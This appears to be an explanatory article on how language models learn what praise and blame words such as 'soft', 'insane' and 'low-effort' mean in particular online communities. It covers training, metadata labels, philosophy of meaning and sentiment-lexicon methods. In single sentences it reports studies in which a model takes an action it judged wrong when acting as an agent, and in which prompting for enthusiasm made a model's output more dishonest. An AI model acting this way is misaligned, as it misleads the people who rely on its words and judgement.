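# How language models learn what words of praise and blame mean in a particular community

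## Evaluative words and their local meanings

"Soft" is a compliment in some online forums and an insult in others. In *SocialSent*, Hamilton, Clark and colleagues used comments from 2014 to estimate how positive or negative common words were in 250 forums on Reddit. "Soft" was positive in r/TwoX, a forum about women's perspectives and gender, and negative in r/sports. "Crazy" and "insane" were negative in r/TwoX and positive in r/sports. A language model that summarises or moderates comments for both forums will misread one of them if it gives these words a single meaning.

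"Soft" in r/sports is an evaluative word, which means that people use it to call something good or bad. Some evaluative words only evaluate ("good", "awful"), while others also describe ("elegant", "toxic", "low-effort"). A word's polarity is whether its evaluation is positive, negative or neutral. Its general sense is the meaning most speakers of the language would give it without context. Its local sense is the meaning it regularly has among the members of one community, which excludes one person's private joke.

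The line between evaluative and descriptive words is blurry. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, distinguish evaluative adjectives such as "awful" and "courageous" from descriptive ones such as "narrow", and put words like "sunny" in a separate class because these describe something that people happen to value. "Soft" in its general sense probably belongs with "sunny", but calling a hockey player "soft" is a criticism. A descriptive word can therefore have an evaluative local sense, which a ready-made list of evaluative words will miss.

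### Communities and registers

Local senses of words grow in what sociolinguists call communities of practice. In Stanford University's *Communities of Practice, Style and Personae*, the linguist Penelope Eckert defines a community of practice as people who come together around "mutual engagement in some common endeavor". Their ways of talking, beliefs and values emerge from what they do together. The definition doesn't depend on age, gender or place, so it includes a surgical team but not left-handed people as a group. One person belongs to several such communities and may use the same word differently in each.

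The psychologist Herbert Clark held that word knowledge divides into "communal lexicons", and that two strangers must work out which communities they share before they know which words they can use with what meaning. Del Tredici and Fernández (2018) start from this idea in *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice*. They looked for such lexicons in three programming subreddits and three football ones, with a sample from all of Reddit as the baseline. Some words changed meaning across a whole topic ("box" in football, "scope" in programming). Other changes appeared in only one forum, such as that of Manchester United supporters, so the topic alone does not explain them.

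Most words shifted little or not at all, but a few shifted a lot. When the researchers gave a small language model the general version of the ten most shifted football words, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) rose by a median of 40%, while it did not rise for the ten least shifted words. *Using Sentiment Induction to Understand Variation in Gendered Online Communities* (2018) applies the same idea to sentiment in forums for men and for women. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) found the most distinctive language in medium-sized communities with loyal, active users who talk to one another a lot.

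Register is the way of speaking or writing that suits a situation, such as a forum reply or an academic review. It is distinct from community, since the same people change register several times a day. A researcher may write "this is sick" to a labmate and "a significant contribution" in a review, about the same paper and with the same opinion of it. Aggarwal, Diep and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Online Community Engagement through Stancetaking*, scored Reddit sentences for formality on a scale from 0 to 1. "This is incredibly insightful advice" scored 0.79, and "Not gonna lie, that's incredibly lame" scored 0.10. They masked "incredibly" before scoring, so the whole difference comes from the words around it. A model can know every local sense in a forum and still write replies that are too formal for it.

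### Four ways in which local meaning departs from general meaning

**Reversed polarity.** "Sick" means ill or disgusting to most speakers and excellent to many skateboarders. Such reversals also happen outside slang. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that about 5% of positive or negative English words changed polarity between 1850 and 2000; "terrific", for example, once implied terror. But a word can also seem to have reversed when it has only lost its evaluation and become an intensifier. Aggarwal and colleagues quote a comment from a support forum for people giving up pornography: "I hope you are insanely proud of yourself!" Here "insanely" only strengthens "proud", just as "incredibly" strengthens "stupid" in a comment from another forum. One should therefore check that a word still expresses praise or blame before recording it as reversed.

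Communities can define a word the same way but apply it by different standards. "Low-effort" is a criticism nearly everywhere, and most people would define it as showing too little work, but communities differ on how much work is enough. In a hypothetical case, a three-line answer without sources is perfectly good in a forum for quick phone repairs, but the moderators of a history forum remove it as low-effort. A model that knows the definition and knows that the word is a criticism could still get every decision in the history forum wrong.

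Philosophers have studied such words as thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that to call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in some way and that the agent put herself first. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, carry little or no description. Thick concepts often depend on culture, and two societies may understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it.

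John McDowell's argument about outsiders applies to rule-writing. Suppose "low-effort" could be separated into a neutral description (under fifty words, no sources) and a feeling of disapproval. An outsider could then learn only the description and sort posts exactly as members do, without knowing why members object to low-effort ones. McDowell thinks the outsider would fail, because members extend the word to new cases by grasping its point. For example, a forty-word answer that settles the question is short and unsourced, but nobody would call it low-effort. Not all philosophers agree that evaluation and description are inseparable in such words. Some hold that the evaluation belongs to how people use the words, not to what they mean. The dispute matters in practice because a moderator who writes a checklist is relying on McDowell being wrong. One can measure how well the checklist works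 on posts its writer did not foresee.

A speaker can imply a judgement without stating it. For example, someone asks a colleague how a talk was, and the colleague answers, "Interesting." The word is usually mildly positive, but the listener takes it to mean that the talk was weak.

The standard account of such cases comes from Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which separates what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, or means without saying. Grice held that conversation rests on a cooperative principle, under which speakers are expected to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. The principle includes maxims of quantity (be as informative as needed), quality (be truthful), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). A listener who asks a colleague for a verdict on a talk and hears "interesting" can infer "weak" roughly as follows. The colleague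 sat through the talk and could have given a verdict, but "interesting" gives almost none, which seems to violate the maxim of quantity. If the colleague is still cooperating, there must be a reason for holding back, most likely that the verdict is unkind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* recounts Grice's example of a reference letter for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance at tutorials. Although every word is favourable, the letter ruins the candidate's chances.

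Grice held that a listener needs background knowledge, as well as the words and the context, to work out an implicature. For words of praise and blame, that knowledge includes how freely the community gives praise. Calling work "interesting" is damning in a department where people call everything brilliant, but it may be high praise in one where people rarely praise anything.

Speakers can cancel a judgement they only imply, which helps distinguish it from a word's meaning. Where "interesting" usually implies "weak", a speaker can still say "Interesting, and I'm changing my own method because of it" without contradiction. If "interesting" had become a fixed local word for "weak", the same addition would need explaining. Implicatures do sometimes become ordinary word meanings, so the line between an implied judgement and a local sense moves over time. Speakers can also cancel the evaluation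 in thick words, but more easily in some cases than in others. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, report that speakers can take back the praise in "friendly" more easily than the blame in "rude".

A serious weakness of Grice's theory is that the same reasoning that yields the right implicature also yields many that nobody draws. "Interesting" is less informative than "the second half was too long", yet no listener concludes that the second half was the right length. According to the encyclopedia entry, the derivations look convincing because we already know the answer. Some critics conclude that many implicatures rest on custom, meaning that people in a group habitually use certain forms to hint at certain things, and newcomers pick up the habit. If they are right, implied judgement is more local than Grice's general principles suggest,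 and a model might learn a good deal of it from examples. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, adds that Gricean theory rests on assumptions about human speakers that fit a text predictor badly. Grice's scheme still describes what a competent reader should conclude from a remark, but a model may not reach that conclusion by the same reasoning.

The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who uses it. Members of the targeted group use the word among themselves with pride or affection. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) includes "queer" and "butch" among its examples. Two people can post the same sentence, one as a greeting and the other as an attack, and the wording doesn't show which is which. Denitto and Savoldi faced this problem when they collected sentences from Urban Dictionary, a user-written slang dictionary. It has no reliable information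 about who wrote an entry, so they discarded the ambiguous cases. A model that sees only the text of a comment has the same problem but can't discard the comment.

### Training stages and agreement between raters

A model can pick up a local sense at several points. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns to predict text from a very large collection, which may include the community's own posts. Evaluation leaves traces in such text. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* found that the words that usually appear near a given word in large collections predict how easily people can cancel the evaluation in it. Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or decisions, such as one forum's past removals. A prompt, the text that a user or developer gives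 the model when using it, can supply a definition or examples but leaves the model itself unchanged.

To judge any of this, one needs a right answer to compare with, and usually the only source is people who know the community. They will not always agree, and some of their agreement is luck. An agreement statistic corrects for the luck. The simplest, Cohen's kappa, is for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

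Suppose two members of a forum label the same 100 comments as praise or criticism, and each calls half of them praise. If they labelled at random, they would agree on about 50, but they agree on 70. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. On this scale 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so 70% agreement is only two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

The correction for chance agreement is larger when the labels are lopsided. If both members call 90% of the comments praise, chance agreement is 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only about 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two raters and missing labels. A low value may mean that the raters were careless, or that the community has no settled local sense, in which case no model can be right or wrong about it.

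### Having a sense, using it and acting on it

Saying that a model "knows" a community's language may mean that the model has learned the local meanings of words, that it uses those meanings without a reminder, or that it acts on them when it writes, sorts or decides. A single test score often combines all three.

Denitto and Savoldi's experiment, from August 2026, shows that a model can know a word's local meaning without using it. They asked models to define queer slang terms, first with the bare word and then with an example sentence and an instruction to answer as an expert on queer internet slang. They read 50 answers per condition and judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70% correct to 100%, and Llama 4 Scout from 64% to 90%. Without the cues, the models tended to give the everyday meaning of words like "bear", which among gay men means a large, hairy man. Those answers are weak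 evidence of ignorance, since someone who asks about "bear" with no context probably means the animal. Success with the cues doesn't prove that a model already knew the slang meaning either, since both models failed to define "lesbotorium" on its own and worked it out from the sentence. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure used. With the same change of prompt, Claude's score for automatically measured similarity to reference definitions rose only from 0.85 to 0.86.

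A model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but even after a correct definition they failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing or editing an example. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. The models are now old and the concepts were textbook ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would handle a term like "low-effort".

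Newer work on other subjects has also found a gap between what models recognise and how they act. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) reports that models recognised cultural associations in a knowledge test more often than they acted on them in a decision, by 0.22 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap existed before any instruction training. *Principled Under Pressure* (October 2026) reports a similar gap in moral judgment, where a model can judge an action wrong as an observer and then take that action when it is the agent.

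The operational meaning of an evaluative word in a prompt is the effect it has on the model's output, whatever definition the model would give. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) measured this for two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. When told to write something "enthusiastic", Llama 3 produced text that was more dishonest than its ordinary output 97% of the time, an effect that asking it to define the word would not have revealed.

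## How training gives a model local senses

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Nobody labels the text with the community that wrote it or with what "insane" means there, but the words that follow "that was insane" differ between communities. On a sports forum the next words may be "what a player", and on a legal advice forum they may be "you should report him". A model that can infer the kind of forum from the earlier words will predict the later ones better, so training favors this ability.

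### Inferring the community from the text

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, put this into a formula, using the example of a model that learns from a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. It works for any number of sources:

P(next word | context) = sum over all sources of P(source | context) × P(next word | source, context)

The bar means "given", and the context is all the text so far. A source can be a website, a single forum or a register. For each possible source, the formula multiplies the probability that the text comes from it by the probability of the word in that source, then adds up the products. The formula is a law of probability, so it describes what an ideal predictor would output, not how a neural network computes its output. The network need not contain anything like a list of forums.

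An example with illustrative numbers shows how this works for an evaluative word. Suppose that 20% of the uses of "insane" in the training text come from a sports forum, where the word is praise 90% of the time. In all other sources it is praise 10% of the time. (Strictly, the model predicts words and not polarity, but the polarity shows in the words that follow.) If the context gives no hint of the source, the probability of praise is

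0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Now suppose that the context contains a cue, such as "playoffs", that is 20 times likelier on the sports forum than elsewhere. Before the cue, the odds that the text came from the sports forum were 1 to 4. The cue multiplies them by 20, which makes them 5 to 1, or a probability of about 0.83. The probability of praise becomes

0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.1 ≈ 0.77

What the model has learned about "insane" in each source is the same in both calculations. Only its estimate of the source has changed.

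We can also calculate how much training rewards the inference. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit. In the example, the average penalty per use of "insane" is 0.83 bits for a model that ignores the source and always answers 0.26, compared with 0.47 bits for a model that always correctly identifies the source. Training pushes the model towards the smaller penalty wherever the context makes that possible. Del Tredici and Fernández's football words show the same kind of penalty in real forums.

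Without a cue, a model that has to choose one reading will always choose the majority sense. In this example, the probability of praise is 0.26, so the model will choose blame every time and misread 90% of the sports forum's uses. Praise becomes the better guess only when a cue is more than four times as likely on the sports forum as elsewhere.

A model needs much stronger cues to apply a small community's sense of a word. If the sports forum supplied only 0.1% of the uses of "insane", the same "playoffs" cue would raise the probability of praise to just 0.12. To raise it to 0.5, a cue would have to be about a thousand times more likely there than elsewhere. A model may therefore have learned a small forum's local sense well and still almost never use it, unless the context contains a cue as distinctive as the forum's name.

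The wording of a prompt also gives the model cues, whether or not the writer intends them. Castillo and colleagues point out that a few Reddit-like sentences could put a model into a "Reddit mode". Formal writing should have the opposite effect. A moderator who describes a case in formal prose and quotes one short comment from the forum gives the model more evidence of an office than of a forum.

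Models show the same default with facts that vary by place. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) give the example of a model asked when the school year starts. It will answer September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia, India and Japan. They argue that the model has probably learned the other dates too but fails to choose among them. The models in Denitto and Savoldi's experiment did something similar when they took "bear" on its own to mean the animal.

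A model can get a local sense wrong for two reasons, which match the two factors in the formula. It may never have learned how the forum uses the word, in which case it needs more text from the forum. Or it may have learned the use but not recognised the forum, in which case it needs a better cue. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

It is hard to check whether ordinary training on web text produces this kind of inference, because nobody knows all the sources of the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues used an artificial language instead in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). They generated each text in five steps and chose one of two sets of grammar rules at each step, which made 32 possible grammars. They then trained a small model to predict the texts, without telling it which grammar had produced each one. Simple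 classifiers could recover the grammar from the model's internal activity, even early in a text. Given the first five symbols of a text, the model completed it grammatically 81% of the time. Nobody had trained the model to identify grammars, so it must have learned to do so from prediction alone. However, real communities overlap far more than these grammars do, and their members don't follow fixed rules.

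### Labelling training texts by source

A developer can also put a label naming the source in front of each training text. The model then doesn't have to infer the source, and the sum in the formula reduces to a single term.

Noble and Bernardy (2022), in *Conditional Language Models for Community-Level Linguistic Variation*, trained small language models on 20.4 million Reddit messages from 2015, taken from 510 forums. Each model learned a list of 16 numbers for each forum and used it to predict that forum's messages. This forum information improved the best model's perplexity only slightly, from 68.7 to 66.0 (about 4%), and made some designs worse. One would expect a small average gain if most words mean the same everywhere and a message's text often reveals its forum anyway. The gain was largest on forums about a single video game, sports team or subculture, and smallest on general ones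 such as r/relationships and r/advice.

The lists of numbers also showed which forums use similar language. One such pair was r/exmormon, for people who have left a church, and r/Catholicism, for practising members of another, although the two forums share few members. A model that pools what it learns from forums with a shared vocabulary could carry the polarity of a word like "devout" from one to the other, where it may well be wrong.

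Later experiments put labels on general web text, mostly to make training more efficient. The best known method is Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), which Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the domain of its web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, which the model sees but doesn't have to predict. For the last 10%, the "cooldown", the documents come without addresses so that the model learns to work without them. On prompts without addresses, a model trained without the cooldown averaged 50.3 across ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

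With the cooldown, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An ordinary model of the same size needed 240 billion tokens to reach that score, so MeCo used 33% less data. The researchers trained each model only once and did not study how post-training changes the effect.

Putting a web address in front of a prompt also changed the model's output. On a test of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also raised the score. Starting from Wikipedia's address made toxic output less likely in the MeCo model and, to a lesser degree, in an ordinary model, which had evidently learned to link the address with a way of writing from ordinary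 training.

To find out why the labels helped, Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, so that all pages from one site still shared a label but the label had no meaning. The average score was again 56.7. The labels must therefore have made training more efficient by grouping texts that belong together. Grouping can't fully explain the steering, though, because an address that never occurred in training belongs to no group and can only steer the model through the words in it. If a forum has an opaque name, its label would presumably steer the model only if it had appeared in training.

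Not every kind of label speeds up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds on a model of similar size. With full web addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the score an ordinary model reached after 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Ratings of how educational a page was and labels for its topic and format did not speed up training, though the topic and format labels still gave users a good way to steer the model. The researchers could not reproduce MeCo's gain, perhaps because they used different data, models and tests.

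A follow-up study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025), suggests that the failed labels were too coarse. It used a quality score at least ten times finer than the old one, and free-form descriptions of each page's topic and format written by another model. Both now sped up training. Adding the fine quality score to the web address brought no lasting benefit over using either alone. Finer labels probably matter even more for learning local senses. A label such as "sport" or "social media" can't help a model tell forums where "soft" is praise from forums where it is an insult, because the label covers both.

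Labels can also do harm. Higuchi and colleagues trained more models on their artificial language, with half of the training texts carrying labels that revealed the rules chosen at one, three or all five of the steps. They then tested each model by giving it the start of an unlabeled text to complete. The table shows the share of completions that were grammatical.

| Steps revealed by labels in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
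|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Given only five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely, and classifiers used to identify the grammar from their internal activity did no better than chance. According to the researchers, a model given a label doesn't have to estimate the source, so it gets better at predicting text from a known source and worse at recognising an unknown one. With longer prompts, the source becomes obvious and the weakness mostly disappears. The average penalty on next-symbol predictions was nearly identical in all four models, so a developer who watched only that figure would have missed the weakness.

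This result matters for forum comments, which are often short and reach a model without a label. But it comes from an artificial language, and the damage seems much milder in real text. In the first study by Fan's group, the model trained with full web addresses scored about the same as an ordinary one on test prompts without examples (46.9 against 46.7).

MAPLE comes closest to testing whether a model changes its answer to suit the community. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on English-language news, with or without labels for web address, country and continent. They asked the models questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as which football league is the top one. They asked each question twice, naming a different country each time, and a model passed the pair if its preference moved towards the right answer both times. The model with 3 billion parameters passed 21.4%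 of the pairs when trained without labels and 24.1% when trained with them. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 6.0% and 7.8%. Tripling the size of the model raised the pass rate far more than adding labels did. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so we can learn little about today's leading models from the low pass rates.

The same researchers also left one continent at a time out of the training data. Predictions for that continent's news got worse, even with labels. A label can help a model use what it has learned about a community, but it can't replace the community's own writing.

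Developers of large models have taken up the idea. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes starting each pretraining text with a readable label that gives the text's content type, language, domain and source.

These experiments test how models infer or use the source of a text, but none tested whether a model had learned that "insane" is praise in one forum and blame in another. The closest result is the larger MAPLE model's 5.1-point gain on NormAd, a test of judgements about social norms in different cultures. Models probably learn local senses in the same way, since these senses also make text easier to predict once the source is known. They may be harder to learn than facts, because news articles state outright which league is the top one, while hardly anybody on a sports forum writes that "insane" is a compliment.

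### Whether text alone can give a word its meaning

Even if a model infers the forum correctly and predicts its comments well, some researchers would deny that it has learned what "insane" means there. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, which concern something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text receives the expressions but not the intents, so it can't learn the relation between them, however much text there is.

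Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. Two stranded English speakers, A and B, send each other messages over the cable, and the octopus becomes very good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. When A describes a new invention, a catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things, and A is satisfied. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

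The octopus's reply about the catapult is an evaluation, although Bender and Koller don't discuss it as one. The octopus praises the catapult without any view of what makes one good, and A accepts the praise because A assumes that someone has judged the design. If their argument is right, a model that calls a post "low-effort" is in the same position. It has learned which posts and replies occur with the word but not what members want from a post when they object to one, so it should misapply the word to new kinds of posts. McDowell makes a similar prediction about an outsider who has only a checklist.

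Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems that learn solely by predicting text, which is how they define "language model". They accept that other training signals could teach some aspects of meaning. Current models usually get such signals in post-training, for example from people's ratings, and many also learn from images. Even plain text can contain more than form. Bender and Koller concede that a collection of computer code may include tests that pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs, and that a learner that could recognise these tests would have partial access to what the code means.

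Forum threads contain something similar, since a post often comes with a verdict and sometimes with reasons. Members of a history forum are judging text, so a model can learn from both the post and the verdict. When hockey fans call a player soft, the model gets the verdict but not the play. The objection is therefore weaker for "low-effort" than for "soft". Even on the history forum, though, moderators usually remove the worst posts, so the training text may include their explanations but not the posts themselves.

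Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a word's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because of how it relates to paying, letters and delivery. They reject the idea that meaning depends on a link to objects, since "justice" and "wit" are meaningful but have no object one could point to. People's concepts shape what they write, so a model can recover some of these relations from text, much as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

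This reply suits evaluative words better than most other words. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, alongside others such as colour and valence (how positive or negative something is). The role of "low-effort" would include its links to missing sources, removal and being told to try again, all of which a forum's members write about. A word with different links in two forums therefore expresses two concepts, even if the dictionary has one entry for it. These links may not convey the forum's standard, and to learn that a model needs examples of posts that members accepted and posts that they rejected.

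Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that words must be linked to the world but argue that speakers need not make the link themselves. In their example, Luke has heard only one thing about the mathematician Peano, the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. His word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean elms by "elm", because they defer to those who can. If a language model belongs to the community whose texts it has learned from, its words could refer in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it does belong.

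On this view, someone can mean what a group means by a word and still use it incorrectly. A newcomer who calls a good post "low-effort" is using the forum's word but misapplying it, which is why members can correct the newcomer. A model might be in the same position, so even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a moderator can't be sure the model will apply the word well.

It is also unclear which group a model would defer to. In a footnote, Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave the reference of its words indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. For evaluative words, this looks like the earlier problem of the missing cue, because if a prompt gives no hint of the forum, there may be no fact about which community's sense of "insane" the model is using.

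Critics of this view think a model can't borrow meanings at all. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) appeals to the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention. They warn against demanding more of models than of children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

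*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on Wittgenstein to make a different objection. It argues that words have their significance within shared practices, in which people use them, respond to one another and correct mistakes, and that reproducing the resulting patterns doesn't make a model a participant. The objection is strongest for words such as "low-effort", because community members settle what counts as low-effort by arguing over cases.

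The corrections in a model's pretraining text are all directed at other people. A moderation model comes closer to taking part in such exchanges when members can appeal its decisions and its developers retrain it on the appeals.

Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2022 poll in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It also reports a proposal by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick to study the question empirically by checking whether models' internal representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. Someone who relies on a model's use of "low-effort" can similarly test it on posts that community members have already judged.

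But those judgements may not stay independent of the model. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that if a word's meaning depends partly on a community's practice, a technology that takes part in the practice can change the meaning. If a model removes posts as "low-effort" for a year, members may start to use the word for whatever the model removes. A test based on their latest judgements would then partly measure how well the model agrees with its own earlier decisions, so it is worth keeping some judgements from before the model arrived.

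## Finding out what a word means in a community

To judge whether a model has read "insane" correctly, a researcher needs to know how the forum's members use the word. If members have already written a glossary, consulting it takes almost no effort. Statistics on the forum's comments require some computing and a few days of work. Collecting judgements from members takes the most effort, but these are the only direct evidence of what members mean.

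### Glossaries

Some communities write glossaries for newcomers. In *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT*, Lucy and Bamman looked for glossaries in 474 large Reddit forums and found 57. These averaged 72 terms and ranged from 4 to 251. Their great advantage over statistics, which give only numbers, is that community members explain the words in plain language.

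A few members decide what goes into a community's glossary, and they leave things out. The r/fitness glossary omitted "dips", which regularly refers to an exercise there, while other glossaries listed general internet terms such as "lol". Some entries are words that members hardly ever use, and about 29% of the single-word entries were too rare in the comments to score.

Glossaries are probably even less complete for evaluative words. People write glossaries to explain words that puzzle newcomers, such as "envy" in a forum about the game Overwatch, where it is the name of a team. Newcomers to a hockey forum think they already know what "soft" means, so nobody thinks to list it. A word missing from a glossary may therefore still have a local sense.

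### Polarity from the community's own text

The polarity scores for "soft" and "insane" in r/sports and r/TwoXChromosomes came from a method called SentProp. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (Hamilton, Clark and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which is designed for collections of about ten million words, a realistic size for a busy forum. It needs only a few words whose polarity is already known, and no labelled comments.

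SentProp starts with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how a community uses each word. The program counts how often two words, a and b, occur within four words of each other and compares this with chance:

association(a, b) = max( log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ], 0 )

The result is zero for words that appear together no more often than chance would predict. The program then compresses the table of all these associations into a vector of 300 numbers for each word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, even if they never appear together. Since the text comes from one forum, the vectors reflect that forum's usage.

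Next, the program builds a graph by linking each word to its nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar vectors. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The weight of a link is arccos(−cosine), which is 3.14 for a cosine of 1 and 1.57 for a cosine of 0. Even a barely related neighbour gets half the maximum weight, so which words are linked matters more than how strong the links are.

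Polarity then spreads through the graph from seed words. For Reddit, the researchers used ten positive seeds, including "love", "awesome" and "nice", and ten negative ones, including "hate", "awful" and "nasty". One can picture a walker who starts at a positive seed, steps at random from word to word along the links, and now and then jumps back to a seed. Words that the walker reaches often get a high positive score. The program calculates this by repeating one update until the scores stop changing:

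p(t+1) = β × T × p(t) + (1 − β) × s

Here p(t) is the list of all words' scores after t updates, and T is the table of normalised link weights. In the list s, each seed has the value 1 divided by the number of seeds, and every other word has 0. β sets how much a word's score depends on its neighbours versus the seeds.

Take a graph of four words with illustrative weights: "awesome" has a link of weight 3 to "insane", "insane" has one of weight 2 to "soft", and "soft" has one of weight 3 to "awful". The only positive seed is "awesome", β is 0.9, and every word starts at 1/4. To normalise a link, one divides its weight by the square root of the product of the two words' total weights. "Awesome" has a total of 3 and "insane" a total of 5, so their link becomes 3 / √(3 × 5) = 0.775. The link between "insane" and "soft" becomes 2 / √(5 × 5) = 0.4. The first update for "insane" is

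0.9 × (0.775 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.264

"Soft" also gets 0.264, because the seed's extra 0.1 has so far reached only "awesome". In the second update it reaches "insane", and the scores of "soft" and "insane" begin to differ. A second walk starts from the negative seed, "awful". The final score, in the last column, is the positive result divided by the sum of the positive and negative results.

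| Word | Start | One update | Two updates | Final, positive walk | Final, negative walk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awesome | 0.25 | 0.274 | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.130 | 0.69 |
| insane | 0.25 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.266 | 0.186 | 0.59 |
| soft | 0.25 | 0.264 | 0.217 | 0.186 | 0.266 | 0.41 |
| awful | 0.25 | 0.174 | 0.184 | 0.130 | 0.286 | 0.31 |

Dividing by the sum removes the advantage of words with many links, which score high in both walks. Finally, the program rescales the results so that the forum's average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A score of 0 therefore means average for the forum, not necessarily neutral. In the example, "insane" ends at +0.60 and "soft" at −0.60.

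The normalisation formula in the SentProp preprint is almost certainly misprinted. It reads T = D^(1/2) E D^(1/2), where E holds the link weights and D the totals, so it multiplies by the square roots of the totals instead of dividing by them. The preprint credits the method to Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues. Their paper, *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, uses D^(−1/2) on both sides and explains that the updates need this normalisation to converge. With the positive exponents, the first update would take "insane" from 0.25 to 4.86, and each further update would multiply its score by roughly sixteen.

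The choice of seeds can distort the result, so the researchers ran the procedure 50 times, each time with a random seven of the ten positive seeds and seven of the ten negative ones. The standard deviation of a word's 50 scores shows how much its polarity depends on the seeds. In *Using Sentiment Induction to Understand Variation in Gendered Online Communities*, a later study of nine gendered forums, "weakness" scored −2.06 in r/xxfitness (standard deviation 0.56) and +0.91 in r/actuallesbians (standard deviation 0.21), which looks like a real difference. "Overdressed" scored −0.67 in r/femalefashionadvice, but with a standard deviation of 0.85, so it is unclear whether the word is positive or negative there.

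Hamilton's group tested SentProp on word lists that people had labelled. With vectors from 20 million words of financial reports, it ranked a random positive word above a random negative one about 92% of the time. With a similar amount of recent general English, it did so about 84% of the time. It did much worse at sorting words into positive, negative and neutral. Its F1 score, which balances missed words against false alarms, was between 53 and 63 out of 100, even though the researchers told the program how many words of each kind to expect. These results suggest that SentProp is better at comparing two words in a forum than at deciding whether one word is evaluative, though none of the lists came from a Reddit forum.

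### What the Reddit scores show

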